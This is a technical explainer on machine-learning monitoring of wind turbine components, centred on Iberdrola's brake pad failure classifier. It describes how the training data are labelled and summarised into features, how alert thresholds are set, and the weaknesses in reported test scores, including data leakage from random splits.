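# Machine-learning monitoring of wind turbine components and the explanations that maintenance decisions need

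## How wind turbines are monitored and who decides on repairs

Wind turbine condition monitoring uses sensor readings to judge the state of a turbine's parts while it runs, so that the operator can repair a part before it breaks. Inspecting the machinery in person means sending someone to the top of the tower, which is well over 100 metres tall on the largest new models. Some operators now feed the readings into machine-learning models, which learn patterns from past data, to flag components that may fail. One such operator is Iberdrola, an energy company with wind farms on land and at sea. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have worked with its staff on warnings about one small part, the brake pad.

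In *Condition monitoring of wind turbine drivetrains*, a review of the field, Kestel, Chesterman and colleagues (2026) write that reducing operation and maintenance costs is critical to making wind energy cheaper. Drawing on the International Renewable Energy Agency, they put these costs at 10 to 30% of the lifetime cost of electricity from onshore projects in 2023, and at 16 to 25% for offshore farms in the G20 countries.

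### The parts that wear and break

A turbine's blades and the hub that holds them form the rotor. The rotor turns a main shaft at 8 to 20 revolutions a minute, according to the US Department of Energy's *How a Wind Turbine Works*, and a main bearing carries that shaft. Most generators need to spin far faster, so a gearbox raises the speed and a second, high-speed shaft drives the generator. Direct-drive turbines have no gearbox and use a large, slow generator. The shafts, main bearing, gearbox and generator sit in the nacelle, the housing on top of the tower. The pitch system turns each blade about its long axis to control how much energy the blade takes from the wind.

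Turning the blades is also the main way to stop the turbine. According to Chesterman's *Condition monitoring and failure diagnosis for wind turbines* (2024), the pitch angle varies between 0 and 30 degrees in normal operation, but at 90 degrees, a position engineers call feathered, the blades no longer drive the rotor and it slows quickly. The mechanical brake then keeps the stopped rotor from moving while people work on it, as the Department of Energy explains.

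How much a turbine relies on its mechanical brake depends on its design. The trade magazine Windpower Engineering & Development lists the brake's duties as including parking, overspeed control and emergency stops. Jason Jonkman wrote in *Braking energy in FAST*, a thread on the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory's forum, that large turbines often use the brake only for parking. The difference is partly due to age. Older pitch systems moved all the blades with one actuator, and if it failed, only the mechanical brake could stop the rotor. On modern turbines, each blade usually has its own actuator.

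The brake is a disc with pads that clamp onto it. It usually sits on the high-speed shaft, where the gearbox has reduced the torque that the brake must resist, as the trade publication Engineer Live explains. The brake must still absorb as much energy during a stop as it would on the low-speed shaft, so the pads need enough area to shed the heat. NASA's *Braking System for Wind Turbines* describes a design in which springs press the pads onto the discs unless compressed air holds them off, so the brake closes by itself if the power fails.

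Pads wear because they slide. A model of another sliding part gives the general form: EPRI (2025), the Electric Power Research Institute, calculates the wear of the brushes that carry current to a turbine's generator as

Q = (W / H) × Σ K(t) X(t)

where Q is total wear, W the contact force, H the hardness of the material and X(t) the distance slid in each time step. The coefficient K(t) changes with speed and temperature. If brake pads follow the same logic, a pad that clamps a stationary disc should hardly wear at all. One that stops a spinning shaft, or drags because it has not fully released, should wear fast and get hot.

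Brake pad wear is hard to track from the ground. Pan (2025), in *Enhancing a Data-Centric Framework for Predictive Maintenance of Wind Turbines*, an MIT thesis that uses Iberdrola's data, writes that managing pad replacement well requires periodic physical measurements, which are costly and put staff at risk. Entezami, Hillmansen and colleagues (2012), in *Condition monitoring of wind turbine brake systems*, likewise found that operators generally inspected brakes manually. They proposed checking brakes indirectly, using the speed of the high-speed shaft and the electrical current drawn by the brake's hydraulic unit, and reported that these measurements could reveal brake faults.

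### What the sensors record

The cheapest source of monitoring data is the turbine's existing control system. It collects SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) data, which include hundreds of signals such as component temperatures, wind speed, rotor speed and power. The system typically samples them once a second and keeps only summaries, such as the mean, minimum and maximum over each ten minutes. These data are useful for detecting damage that develops slowly and gives off heat. Chesterman used temperatures to look for failing gearbox bearings, generator bearings and generator windings at offshore farms. But a ten-minute average smooths away anything that happens within a single turn of a shaft.

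Vibration monitoring uses accelerometers fixed to a bearing or gearbox to detect rapid movement. A change in the strength or frequency of that movement can mean that mechanical damage is forming, and the pattern of frequencies helps an engineer work out which part is at fault. Chesterman calls this the most widely used approach, because the sensors are easy to fit and respond reliably to damage. However, they are extra equipment that someone has to buy and install.

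Oil analysis is used to monitor lubricated parts, especially the gearbox. Magnetic or optical sensors detect debris in the oil, where metal particles are a sign that gears or bearings are shedding material. Other measurements track contamination and oxidation, which show that the oil itself is deteriorating. Acoustic sensors, a newer option, can detect the sound of a sudden crack, but it is hard to separate from the noise of a working turbine.

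The turbine's onboard diagnostic system also logs a warning or an error when, for example, a signal crosses a limit that engineers have set. Each entry has a start time, an end time and a description. An alarm based on a limit can show that a component is too hot now, but it is less useful for detecting slow wear, because the signal may stay under the limit for months.

Evidence of a brake pad's condition is mostly indirect. The inputs to Iberdrola's model include wind readings, vibration readings and temperatures from the brake's hydraulics, none of which measures the pad's thickness.

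### Repair after failure, on a schedule or on a warning

The simplest policy is to run a part until it breaks. This avoids inspections and may be the right choice for a cheap part that is quick to replace. For large parts, it can lead to long outages and very expensive repairs. An unexpected generator failure can stop an offshore turbine for months, and replacing a gearbox or generator at sea requires a jack-up vessel. Chesterman, using figures from 2013, puts the hire of such a vessel at hundreds of thousands of euros a day, compared with thousands for the boats that carry out routine maintenance.

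In scheduled maintenance, technicians inspect or replace parts at fixed intervals, but parts do not wear at fixed rates. For example, technicians replace generator brushes at periodic maintenance, yet EPRI notes industry reports that the brushes tend to wear faster than expected, and replacing them late can cause an electrical fault or a fire. Shortening the interval for every turbine would reduce that risk, but technicians would make more visits and discard parts that are still usable.

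Under condition-based maintenance, operators wait for evidence of damage and act before the component fails. For major components, Kestel and colleagues see the main benefit as letting technicians make a repair up the tower instead of replacing the whole component. Reliable forecasts would also let an operator combine several jobs in one crane hire or boat trip. For major failures, Chesterman asks for at least a month's warning, and preferably several months', because the operator must order the part and find a ship. A shorter warning can still help with a brake pad, because replacing one doesn't require such a ship.

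The operator's potential gain from monitoring depends on the component, and the parts that fail most often are not always the expensive ones. The percentages in the table come from a 2016 survey of offshore turbines that Chesterman summarises. The remarks on consequences also draw on Kestel and colleagues.

| Component | Share of offshore failures | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch system and hydraulics | 13% | Frequent, but usually less costly than gearbox or generator failures |
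| Generator | 12.1% | With the gearbox, 95% of major replacements |
| Gearbox | 7.6% | Typically the longest downtime and largest loss |
| Blades | 6.2% | Third-largest contributor to maintenance costs |
| Main bearing | No figure given | Up to 30% may fail over a turbine's lifetime |

The survey counted 8.3 failures per turbine per year, including 6.2 minor repairs, 1.1 major repairs (€1,000 to €10,000) and 0.3 major replacements (above €10,000). These rates are a poor guide to other wind farms. In the same survey, the offshore failure rate was about eight times the onshore rate, and a study of 76 turbines in China found 2.57 failures per turbine per year. Studies also define failure differently, with some counting any event that needs a repair visit and others counting any stoppage beyond a minimum length. Mechanical failures accounted for more than 75% of all downtime in a 2018 analysis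 that Kestel and colleagues cite.

Brakes are hard to find in outage statistics. *SCADA Data Modeling for Wind Turbine Gearbox Failure Detection Using Machine Learning* (Orozco, Sheng and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a 2015 benchmark of outage lengths that groups mechanical brakes with yaw systems, hydraulics, rotor hubs and the drivetrain. An operator therefore has to use its own records to justify monitoring brake pads.

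### How an alert travels through Iberdrola

Four groups at Iberdrola are involved in getting from a model's output to a repaired brake. Zytek (2025) describes them in an MIT doctoral thesis, *Systems for Usable Machine Learning*, based on interviews and weekly meetings with the company's data analysts, so the account is closest to the analysts' part of the work.

*Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model predicts that the brake pad on turbine 50 will fail, and the temperature of the brake caliper, the clamp that holds the pads, has gone up. The prediction first reaches the monitoring analysts, who watch turbines around the world for many kinds of trouble. A large part of their job is filtering. They can choose to do nothing about turbine 50, include it in the monthly report on the fleet,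 or send an urgent alert. Before deciding, they can check other records. For the brake pad project, Pan lists the turbine's alarms, its stoppages and their causes, and the work orders and notes from earlier repairs.

If the analysts pass the case on, the maintenance engineers, who know the turbine's subsystems, decide what inspection or repair it needs. They agree a plan with the site team responsible for that wind farm. The site team hires contractors, who climb the tower and so bear the physical risk of a false alarm, though they have no part in judging the prediction.

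In 2023, Zytek and colleagues expected engineers to be the main users of the explanation interface, the screens that show a prediction with its reasons. According to the 2025 thesis, however, engineers generally did not work with model outputs directly and saw only what the analysts had compiled for them. An explanation therefore has to satisfy an analyst first, and still make sense after the analyst summarises it for an engineer who may never open the tool.

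Zytek reports that these decisions generally take days, whereas a control room alarm might need a response within minutes, so analysts have time to compare sources and ask colleagues. Inspections are expensive and dangerous, but brake pad failures are also costly.

The model estimates how likely the brake pad is to fail within a set period, but does not recommend whether or when to inspect it. On the classification company DNV's scale for digital twins, which are virtual copies of a machine kept up to date with live data, prediction is level three and recommending an action is level four. Someone at Iberdrola therefore has to make the decision, weighing the probability of failure, the cost of a visit, the weather, the work already planned at the site and the harm that a failed brake would do.

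### Counting right and wrong alerts

A model gives every turbine a probability of failure. People cannot investigate every turbine, so the operator sets a threshold, and a probability above it triggers a failure alert. A few terms describe how good the alerts are. The examples use an invented fleet of 1,000 turbines in which 12 brake pads fail in a year.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
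| Feature | One input to a model | The maximum brake temperature over a week |
| True alarm | An alert that a real failure follows | The model flags turbine 50 and its brake pad fails that month |
| False alarm | An alert that no failure follows | The model flags turbine 12 and its pads prove sound |
| Precision | The share of alerts that are followed by a real failure | 20 alerts in the year, 9 of them before a failure: 45% |
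| Recall | The share of real failures that were preceded by an alert | 12 failures in the year, 9 of them after an alert: 75% |
| Base rate | How often the failure occurs among all turbines in a given period | 12 failures among 1,000 turbines in a year: 1.2% |

These counts are less certain in real operation. If technicians respond to an alert by replacing a worn pad before it fails, the alert looks false unless someone records that the pad was worn.

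When failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if the model is accurate. Zytek and colleagues report around one brake pad failure a month across all of Iberdrola's turbines. Suppose the invented fleet of 1,000 turbines also has one failure a month, and a model that checks it monthly catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of healthy turbines. The model would average 0.9 true alarms and about 10 false ones a month, a precision of roughly 8%. Catching every failure would raise precision only to 9%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 15%.

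## How models turn sensor readings into failure alerts

An alert about a turbine component usually comes from one of two kinds of model. A failure classifier is trained on past failures and estimates the probability that a particular part will fail within a set period. A normal-behaviour model is trained on healthy operation and flags readings that depart from it. Iberdrola's brake pad model is a failure classifier, while Chesterman used normal-behaviour models for gearboxes and generators. The choice of model depends mostly on which records an operator has, and it limits what an analyst can conclude from an alert.

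### Turning maintenance records into training cases

The brake pad models come from Zephyr, software the MIT group wrote to help engineers build prediction models from wind farm records. Hartwell (2023) presented it in *Zephyr*, after Wang (2020) had built an earlier framework for the same job in *A machine learning framework for predictive maintenance of wind turbines*.

Zephyr first links the SCADA data, which has a row for each turbine at each time, to tables of the alarms, stoppages, work orders and repair notes that analysts also consult. Most of these tables include the turbine's identifier, while each repair note includes its work order number. The software can then collect everything on record about a turbine before a given date.

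A classifier also needs past cases with known outcomes. No sensor records the failure of a brake pad, so Zephyr uses the descriptions people wrote of each stoppage. According to Pan, it labels a case a failure if the description mentions brake pads.

Searching stoppage descriptions for mentions of brake pads is an easy way to label failures because the text already exists, but the label shows only that the pads were mentioned. A note that technicians checked the pads and found them sound could count as a failure, and so could a planned replacement. If a technician wrote only "brake fault", the search would miss a real pad failure. The classifier learns these labelling errors, and a test that uses the same labels cannot reveal them.

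Users can also misunderstand what a label means if the documentation is wrong. In the documentation for *Zephyr*, software from MIT's Data to AI Lab, the brake pad function has the description of a different function, which calculates lost power. The lab lists the software as "pre-alpha", a very early stage of development.

### The cut-off time and the lead time

Each training case must contain only the information that an analyst would have had at the time. Zytek sets this up with a cut-off time, after which the model may use no data, and a lead time:

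target time = cut-off time + lead time

If the cut-off time is 1 March and the lead time is 10 days, the features can use readings up to 1 March, and the label comes from 11 March. For a study with Iberdrola's analysts, Zytek trained seven classifiers, one for each lead time from 0 to 30 days in 5-day steps.

Analysts can compare today's predictions across these classifiers' lead times to see when a problem is likely to begin, or they can follow the predictions for one future date as it approaches. For example, the 30-day classifier on 1 March, the 20-day classifier on 11 March and the 10-day classifier on 21 March all make a prediction about 31 March.

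The seven classifiers were trained separately, so their predictions can be inconsistent with each other. Zytek also describes the prediction in two ways, as failure within the lead time and as failure at the target time. For example, a turbine might have a 40% probability at 10 days and 25% at 30 days. These figures contradict each other if they are the chances of failure within each period, because any failure in the first 10 days is also a failure in the first 30. Both could be right if they are the chances that the pad will be in a failed state on that day, because technicians might have replaced it by day 30.

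The date assigned to a failure can also affect what a classifier learns. Pan writes that Zephyr's brake pad function dates a stoppage by its end. If a turbine stopped on 1 March and restarted on 6 March, a cut-off time of 3 March would fall before the recorded date but after the turbine had stopped. The classifier could then learn to recognise a stopped turbine instead of a worn pad. This risk is greatest at the shortest lead times.

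One turbine can supply many training cases. Pan generated 70 cases in a first demonstration with data from 70 turbines. In a second demonstration, Pan took 35 cases per turbine, at 20-day intervals over almost two years.

### Reducing weeks of readings to a row of features

The classifier takes one row of numbers per case, so Zephyr has to compress the readings taken before the cut-off time into that row. In Zytek's version, it first calculates a signal's minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation (a measure of how much the signal varied) within each short interval. It then summarises those values in the same four ways over a longer window.

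This explains some of the odd feature names in the interface that Zytek and colleagues showed in 2023, such as the maximum of "WROT_Brk2HyTmp5_sd". The "sd" is the standard deviation of a brake temperature signal within one interval, and the feature is the largest such value in the window. A high value means the temperature changed a lot within at least one interval.

The number of features grows quickly. Twenty signals with four summaries at each stage would give 320 features (20 × 4 × 4). Zephyr can also add conditional features, such as the highest hydraulic oil temperature while power output was high. Zytek and colleagues reported around 1,400 features in 2023, but Zytek's 2025 thesis reports about 300. The 2023 work also describes a single classifier rather than one for each lead time. These are different versions of the model, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

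More features do not always help when failures are rare. If each of 1,400 irrelevant features had a 1% chance of looking strongly related to the failures by luck, about 14 would.

The summaries also discard the order of the readings. A temperature that rises through 40, 50, 60 and 70 °C has the same minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation as one that falls through the same values. Unless another feature captures the trend, the classifier can't distinguish a brake that is heating up from one that is cooling down.

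### Boosted trees

The classifiers use XGBoost, a widely used program for building boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. The answers lead each case to an end point, or leaf, which holds a number. One small tree predicts poorly, so boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones.

At step t, the program looks for the tree f_t that makes this total as small as possible:

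L = Σ l(yᵢ, ŷᵢ + f_t(xᵢ)) + Ω(f_t)

Here yᵢ is the true outcome of case i, xᵢ is its row of features and ŷᵢ is its score from the trees built so far. The function l measures the error in the new score. The penalty Ω grows with the size of the tree, which makes the model less likely to overfit to individual cases.

The scores are in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure. Suppose the starting score is −3.89, a 2% probability of failure. One tree adds 1.2 because the brake's hydraulic oil was hot for much of the week. Another adds 0.7 because the temperature varied sharply while the turbine produced little power. The total is −1.99, or a probability of about 12%. A real model may add up scores from hundreds of trees.

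XGBoost works well on tables of mixed features and can learn combinations of them, such as that hot oil is more worrying on an idle turbine. Pan chose it partly because it had done well on automatically generated features in an MIT project on health records. However, its trees do not extrapolate. If the hottest brake in the training data reached 95 °C, a reading of 120 °C ends up in the same leaves as one of 95 °C and does not change the score any further.

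### From a probability to an alert

XGBoost normally classifies a case as a failure if its predicted probability of failure is above 50%. Zephyr instead tries many thresholds on the training data and keeps the one that scores best on a measure such as accuracy, precision, recall or the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

The best alert threshold depends on the measure used to choose it. Recall alone would favour a threshold so low that every turbine triggers an alert. Accuracy can favour a threshold too high to trigger any alerts, because if 1 turbine in 1,000 fails in a month, a model that never raises an alert is right 99.9% of the time. Neither measure includes the cost of a visit or a failed brake. A threshold chosen on the training cases may also work less well on new ones, because the model has already adapted to the training cases.

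The probability itself depends on how common failures were in the training data. The scores that Pan reports for the first demonstration imply that 11 of the 21 test cases were failures, and Pan split the data so that the training cases had a similar proportion. In the real fleet, brake pad failures are rare. A model that has seen failures in half of its cases will therefore give probabilities that are far too high for everyday use. Bayes' rule gives a correction:

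real odds = model odds × (odds of failure in the fleet ÷ odds of failure in the training data)

Suppose such a model gives a turbine an 80% probability of failure, which is odds of 4 to 1. If 1% of turbines in the fleet fail in the period, the real odds are 4 × (0.01 ÷ 0.99), or about 0.04, and the probability is about 4%. This assumes that failing and healthy turbines each look the same in the fleet as in the training data. The correction doesn't change the turbines' ranking, so the model could still show which ones to check first. But an analyst who took the 80% literally would send out far too many technicians.

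### What engineers add, and what "brake temperature" means

Engineers can add their knowledge to Zephyr at several points. Hartwell lets them write the rules that label past cases and choose which vibration frequencies to examine, and reports that this expertise raised model performance by up to 48%. Pan's second demonstration adds a warning sign that experts already knew, a brake temperature above 80 degrees. Zephyr checks four signals against this limit and can then calculate the share of readings above it. Pan also removed the alarms, work orders and maintenance notes from the features. A useful side effect is that a work order for new brake pads can't reveal the outcome the model is meant to predict.

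However, it isn't clear what the four signals measure. Pan first describes the feature as showing whether a brake pad's temperature has exceeded 80 degrees. In one sentence of a note to the code, Pan calls the signals both average brake pad temperatures and average hydraulic oil temperatures. The signal names, such as "WROT_Brk1HyTmp1_mean", suggest hydraulics. Zytek and colleagues use a third name, brake caliper temperature, in their example of what an analyst might tell an engineer, but they don't say which signal it refers to.

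Someone reading an alert would interpret a hot brake pad differently from hot hydraulic oil. A hot pad suggests friction, perhaps because the brake has not fully released. Hot oil could also come from a faulty pump, a blocked valve or warm air in the nacelle, so a technician would start by checking different parts. The temperature limit also means something different in each case, because 80 °C is high for hydraulic oil but normal for a pad that has just stopped a spinning shaft.

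The name given to a sensor reading doesn't affect the classifier, which uses only the numbers, but it can affect how people interpret an alert. An analyst who reads "brake pad temperature above 80 degrees" may think that a sensor measured the pad directly and give the alert too much weight. A maintenance engineer who knows that the sensor is in the oil would probably want more evidence before sending anyone up the tower.

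### Comparing a turbine with its healthy self

A normal-behaviour model does not need examples of the failure. It predicts what a reading should be under current conditions, such as wind speed, air temperature and power output, and compares this with the actual reading. The difference is the residual:

r = observed − predicted

The model must learn from healthy data, which are hard to select. For his simpler models, Chesterman left out readings from four months before each known failure to one month after it. This was too little, because some turbines stood still for months after a failure and then ran tests. For later models, he left out four or six months before each failure and 180 days after it, plus six hours on either side of every forced shutdown. The operators' lists also omitted failures they did not consider relevant, some of which had affected temperatures. This approach therefore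 still needs maintenance records, but only to exclude bad periods.

Here is an invented example for a gearbox bearing. Suppose the model has learned that a healthy bearing follows this formula, with air temperature in °C and power in kilowatts:

predicted temperature = 30 + 0.8 × air temperature + 0.015 × power

Single readings are noisy, so the operator averages the residual over three days. On healthy data, this average has a standard deviation of 1 °C. The operator sets the limit at three standard deviations, or 3 °C, and raises an alert when the average stays above it for three days in a row.

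| Day | Air (°C) | Power (kW) | Predicted (°C) | Observed (°C) | Residual (°C) | Three-day average (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,500 | 60.5 | 61.0 | 0.5 | – |
| 2 | 12 | 600 | 48.6 | 50.4 | 1.8 | – |
| 3 | 8 | 2,000 | 66.4 | 71.4 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 5 | 400 | 40.0 | 42.9 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 6 | 1,000 | 49.8 | 54.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 9 | 800 | 49.2 | 54.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

The alert comes on day 6, when the bearing is at 54 °C, cooler than on day 1, when it was healthy at 61 °C. A fixed alarm at 80 °C would have missed the problem. Bach-Andersen found in *A diagnostic and predictive framework for wind turbine drive train monitoring* that modelling simple sensor data could warn of a critical bearing failure more than a month earlier than existing alarm systems.

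An even simpler approach is to compare each turbine with its neighbours. Chesterman takes the median temperature of the same component across the wind farm and subtracts it from each turbine's reading. This removes most effects of weather and season without training a model, and it works as long as more than half of the turbines are healthy. It would miss a fault that develops in most of them at once, such as wear in bearings from the same bad batch. Chesterman also used the result as input to trained models, and found limited evidence that highly complex models then added much.

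### Small deviations and false alarms

Averaging is one way to separate a lasting change from noise. Chesterman uses another, the cumulative sum, which adds up deviations over time:

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + rᵢ − K)

K is an allowance for ordinary variation, and the total returns to zero if the residuals stay small. In the example above, with K = 2 and an alert limit of 5, the total is 3.0 on day 3, 3.9 on day 4 and 6.1 on day 5. The alert would come on day 5, a day earlier than with the three-day average. A second total does the same for readings that are too low.

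Alert limits set at three standard deviations produce more false alarms than expected from statistics alone. If residuals followed a normal distribution, about 0.27% would fall outside these limits, or around 24 hourly readings a year for every signal on every turbine. Requiring several high readings in a row removes fewer of these than it would if the readings were independent, because temperatures change slowly and one high reading tends to follow another.

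Chesterman found strong correlation of this kind in his residuals, so he ran the cumulative sum on the hourly change in the residual instead. This removed much of the correlation. It also cancelled out the small permanent differences between healthy turbines, some of which always run slightly warmer than others. But a bearing that has settled at 4 °C too hot also no longer stands out once its temperature stops changing.

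A model can also raise alerts because the turbine is being operated differently. At one of Chesterman's wind farms, the grid operator began requesting reactive power, which helps keep the grid's voltage stable. Supplying it heated the generators. The models had learned from a period without such requests, so they predicted lower temperatures and produced more false alarms. Replacing a component sometimes had a similar effect, even when the new part had no fault.

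### Autoencoders and physics-informed models

An autoencoder is a neural network that can act as a normal-behaviour model for many signals at once. Its first half compresses the readings into a few numbers, and its second half rebuilds the readings from them. This compression forces the network to learn how the signals usually move together. It therefore rebuilds unusual readings less accurately than healthy ones, and the difference between the original and rebuilt readings serves as the residual.

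One weakness Chesterman noticed is that a fault can affect the residuals of healthy parts. If one bearing is too hot, the network may predict higher temperatures for the parts around it, so their normal temperatures look too low. A large residual therefore does not always mean that a part is damaged.

Researchers are still developing methods for data without failure labels. *Unsupervised Fault Diagnosis and Remaining Lifetime Estimation* (Hes, 2025) presents a deep-learning framework for unlabelled SCADA data from offshore turbines.

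Physics-informed models combine known physical laws with what they learn from data. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) reviews 212 studies of such models for monitoring machines. Developers can add physics through the training data, for instance by including simulated faults. They can also build it into the model's structure, so that the model cannot make certain impossible predictions. Or they can penalise predictions that break a physical law during training, such as a prediction that a bearing cools while friction adds more heat than the air removes. Some studies combine a physical model with a learned one.

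An engineer could estimate brake pad wear with a formula like the one EPRI applies to generator brushes. If the turbine recorded when the brake closed and how fast the shaft was turning, the engineer could calculate how far the disc slid under the closed brake. That distance would be a more direct measure of wear than the maximum oil temperature.

Across the studies, Braun and colleagues found that models that incorporate physics made consistently better predictions than conventional models. They found too little evidence for some of the other claimed benefits, which matters here because researchers often claim that physics makes a model easier to interpret. Most of the studies concern batteries and bearings, and their solutions tend to be specific to one problem.

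### What each kind of alert means

The two designs need different data and fail in different ways.

| | Failure classifier | Normal-behaviour model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Past failures of the component, with reliable dates, and cases without failure | Months of healthy readings, with faulty periods left out |
| Output | Probability of a named failure within a set period | Size of the deviation from the expected reading |
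| Meaning of an alert | The readings resemble those before past failures | The readings are not what the model expects |
| Common cause of false alarms | A pattern that preceded past failures by chance | A change in operation, a new part or a faulty sensor |
| Failures it is likely to miss | Types that are absent from the records | Damage that does not affect the monitored signals |

An alert from a failure classifier is easier to act on because it specifies which component may fail and in what period. But its reliability depends on the failure records used to train the classifier, and Iberdrola collects only about a dozen new examples of brake pad failure a year.

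After a normal-behaviour model raises an alert, the analyst still has to find out why the reading is unusual. A bearing that is 4 °C too hot might have damage, poor lubrication or a badly calibrated sensor. The model gives no probability of failure, and a deviation twice as large does not mean that failure is twice as likely. Chesterman tried to narrow down the cause by combining temperature anomalies with the turbine's status log and searching for patterns that accompany particular failures, which again requires records of past failures.

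A normal-behaviour model is also harder to build for brake pads than for gearbox bearings. A bearing's temperature follows load and weather closely, but a brake should heat up mainly when it clamps or drags, so the model would also need data on when the control system had applied it. An operator could still combine the designs by giving the classifier a residual as a feature, so that its inputs reflected how unusual a temperature was for the conditions as well as how high it was.

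### What averaging hides

Both designs usually work with ten-minute summaries, and some researchers average the data further. Averaging can hide short events, which matter for brakes. Suppose a sensor near the brake reads 40 °C for nine and a half minutes and 100 °C for the remaining 30 seconds. The ten-minute mean is only 43 °C, but the spike is visible in the maximum of 100 °C and the standard deviation of about 13 °C.

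Pan's 80-degree feature uses the mean, so it would miss this event and detect only a brake that stayed hot for much of the ten minutes. That may be the right choice for finding a dragging brake, but someone who reads that the temperature "never exceeded 80 degrees" could easily assume that this rules out brief peaks.

A single bad reading can distort the maximum. In data from one wind farm, Chesterman found many readings of exactly 205.0 °C, which he took to be a default value from the sensor. One such reading would set the maximum for a whole week unless someone removed it first.

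Hourly averages hide even more detail. The average errors of Chesterman's autoencoders were 26 to 31% smaller when a turbine's power was changing than when it was steady. He had expected temperatures to be harder to predict during changes, since components take time to warm up and cool down. He thinks the most likely reason is that hourly averaging had removed most of the rapid changes. If so, the result is weak evidence of how well the models would handle those changes in more detailed data.

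Averages are least useful for vibration, because a movement that swings equally in both directions has a mean of about zero, however violent it is. One feature in the 2023 interface was the maximum of a mean nacelle vibration signal, with a value of −0.0854. Such a value may reflect the sensor's zero point more than how hard the nacelle was shaking.

Vibration monitoring keeps the detail by sampling much faster than a SCADA system. If a damaged spot in a bearing causes 80 impacts a second, a sensor needs more than 160 readings a second to detect that frequency. Software can then split the signal into its frequencies and measure its strength in the band where an engineer expects the damage to appear. It can also calculate the crest factor, which is the signal's peak divided by its root mean square (a measure of overall strength). A sine wave has a crest factor of about 1.4, and occasional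 sharp impacts raise it.

Zephyr can calculate these features from high-frequency data, but Zytek used mainly SCADA data for the brake pad classifiers in the 2025 study. A brief event could therefore affect a prediction only if it changed one of the summaries.

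## Tests on historical turbine data

Researchers usually test a failure model by training it on some past cases and applying it to other past cases with known outcomes. A high score shows that the model can distinguish failures from healthy operation in those records. The score predicts performance on future cases only if the test cases differ from the training cases as much as future ones will, and are labelled correctly. The brake pad models have near-perfect scores, but there are reasons to doubt that their tests meet either condition.

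### A small test on brake pads

Pan split the 70 cases of the first demonstration into 49 for training and 21 for testing. The model had an accuracy of 0.619, a precision of 0.588 and a recall of 0.909. Only one set of whole numbers fits these scores:

| | Model predicted failure | Model predicted no failure |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (11 cases) | 10 | 1 |
| No failure (10 cases) | 7 | 3 |

A rule that always predicts failure would get 11 of the 21 cases right, giving an accuracy and precision of 0.524 and a recall of 1. The model got 13 right. It avoided three of the rule's false alarms but missed one failure. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 0.41 to 0.79, so the test can't show that the model is better than the rule.

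Pan also reports an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.682. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen failure a higher failure probability than a randomly chosen healthy case, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Here the model ranked 75 of the 110 possible pairs (11 × 10) correctly. The uncertainty is again large, with a range of roughly 0.45 to 0.91.

### The revised test

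In Pan's second demonstration, with 35 cases per turbine and the 80-degree features, accuracy rose to 0.985, precision to 0.986 and recall to 0.981, with an F1 score of 0.976.

These figures can't all be right. An F1 score must lie between precision and recall, but the reported F1 score of 0.976 is lower than both. The harmonic mean of the reported precision and recall is 0.983.

The scores are probably mislabelled. *Why did the prediction change?* (Wang, 2024), another MIT thesis on Iberdrola's brake pads, describes what appears to be the same data: 2,441 cases from 70 turbines, of which 943 are failures. A 30% test set would have 733 cases, including about 283 failures. If the model caught 279 of those, missed 4 and raised 7 false alarms, these counts would give all four of Pan's numbers exactly, but with 0.976 as the precision, 0.986 as the recall and 0.981 as the F1 score. The mix-up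 makes little practical difference, since the model made 11 mistakes in 733 cases either way. A rule that never predicts failure would have an accuracy of 61%.

Pan credits the improvement to domain knowledge, but the number of training cases also rose from 49 to about 1,700, and Pan removed several tables from the features. Without a test that changes one of these at a time, nobody can say how much the experts' temperature limit contributed.

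The gain of up to 48% that Hartwell attributes to expert input is also hard to interpret, because the thesis's abstract mentions two case studies but doesn't name the metric. A rise from 0.50 to 0.74 or from 0.60 to 0.89 would be a gain of about 48%. "Up to" also means that this was the best result, not a typical one.

### When the same turbine is in the training and test data

Pan assigned the 2,441 cases to training and testing at random, without keeping each turbine's cases together. This creates a risk of data leakage, where the model learns from information it would not have in real use. With 35 cases per turbine, almost every turbine ends up in both sets. For a typical test case, there is a 91% chance that at least one of its two neighbours, 20 days earlier or later, is in the training set.

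Cases from the same turbine that are close in time can be almost identical. Pan's code sets no limit on how far back the data for each feature can go, so a case 420 days into a turbine's record shares about 95% of its readings with the one at 400 days. A maximum over the whole record can never fall, so the length of one very long stoppage in spring would stay in every later row for that turbine and could identify the turbine.

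Some of Wang's features could identify a turbine even more directly, such as the maximum and the sum of the work order numbers attached to its stoppages. An order number is unrelated to the condition of a brake, but it can reveal which turbine a case comes from or roughly when it occurred.

Recognising the turbine helps a model only if that turbine's cases tend to have the same label, and there are signs that they do. The 943 failure labels average more than 13 per turbine in about two years, yet Zytek and colleagues report around one brake pad failure a month across Iberdrola's whole fleet. The same failure may therefore have been labelled many times, and a random split could then put it in both the training and test data. Or the text search may have labelled many stoppages as failures when the pads had not failed.

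None of this shows that leakage did inflate the scores. Pads wear gradually, and a model that had really learned the signs of wear might also do well. Pan could find out by splitting the same data differently:

| Split | How it works | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| By turbine | Train on 49 turbines and test on the other 21 | Whether the model works on turbines it has never seen |
| By date | Train on cases before a certain date and test on later ones | Whether the model will keep working on the same turbines |
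| By both | Test only on later cases from unseen turbines | Whether the model could move to new turbines in a later period |

A split by date also needs a gap between the training and test periods. If the test period starts on 1 January, a training case with a cut-off time of 20 December and a lead time of 30 days has its outcome on 19 January, inside the test period. The researcher has to leave such cases out of the training data.

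For Iberdrola, the split by date is closest to how analysts would use the model. The split by turbine would check most clearly for leakage, because a sharp fall in scores would suggest the model had relied on recognising turbines. Other users of Zephyr may have the same problem, since the quick-start guide from MIT's Data to AI Lab also splits cases at random without grouping them by turbine.

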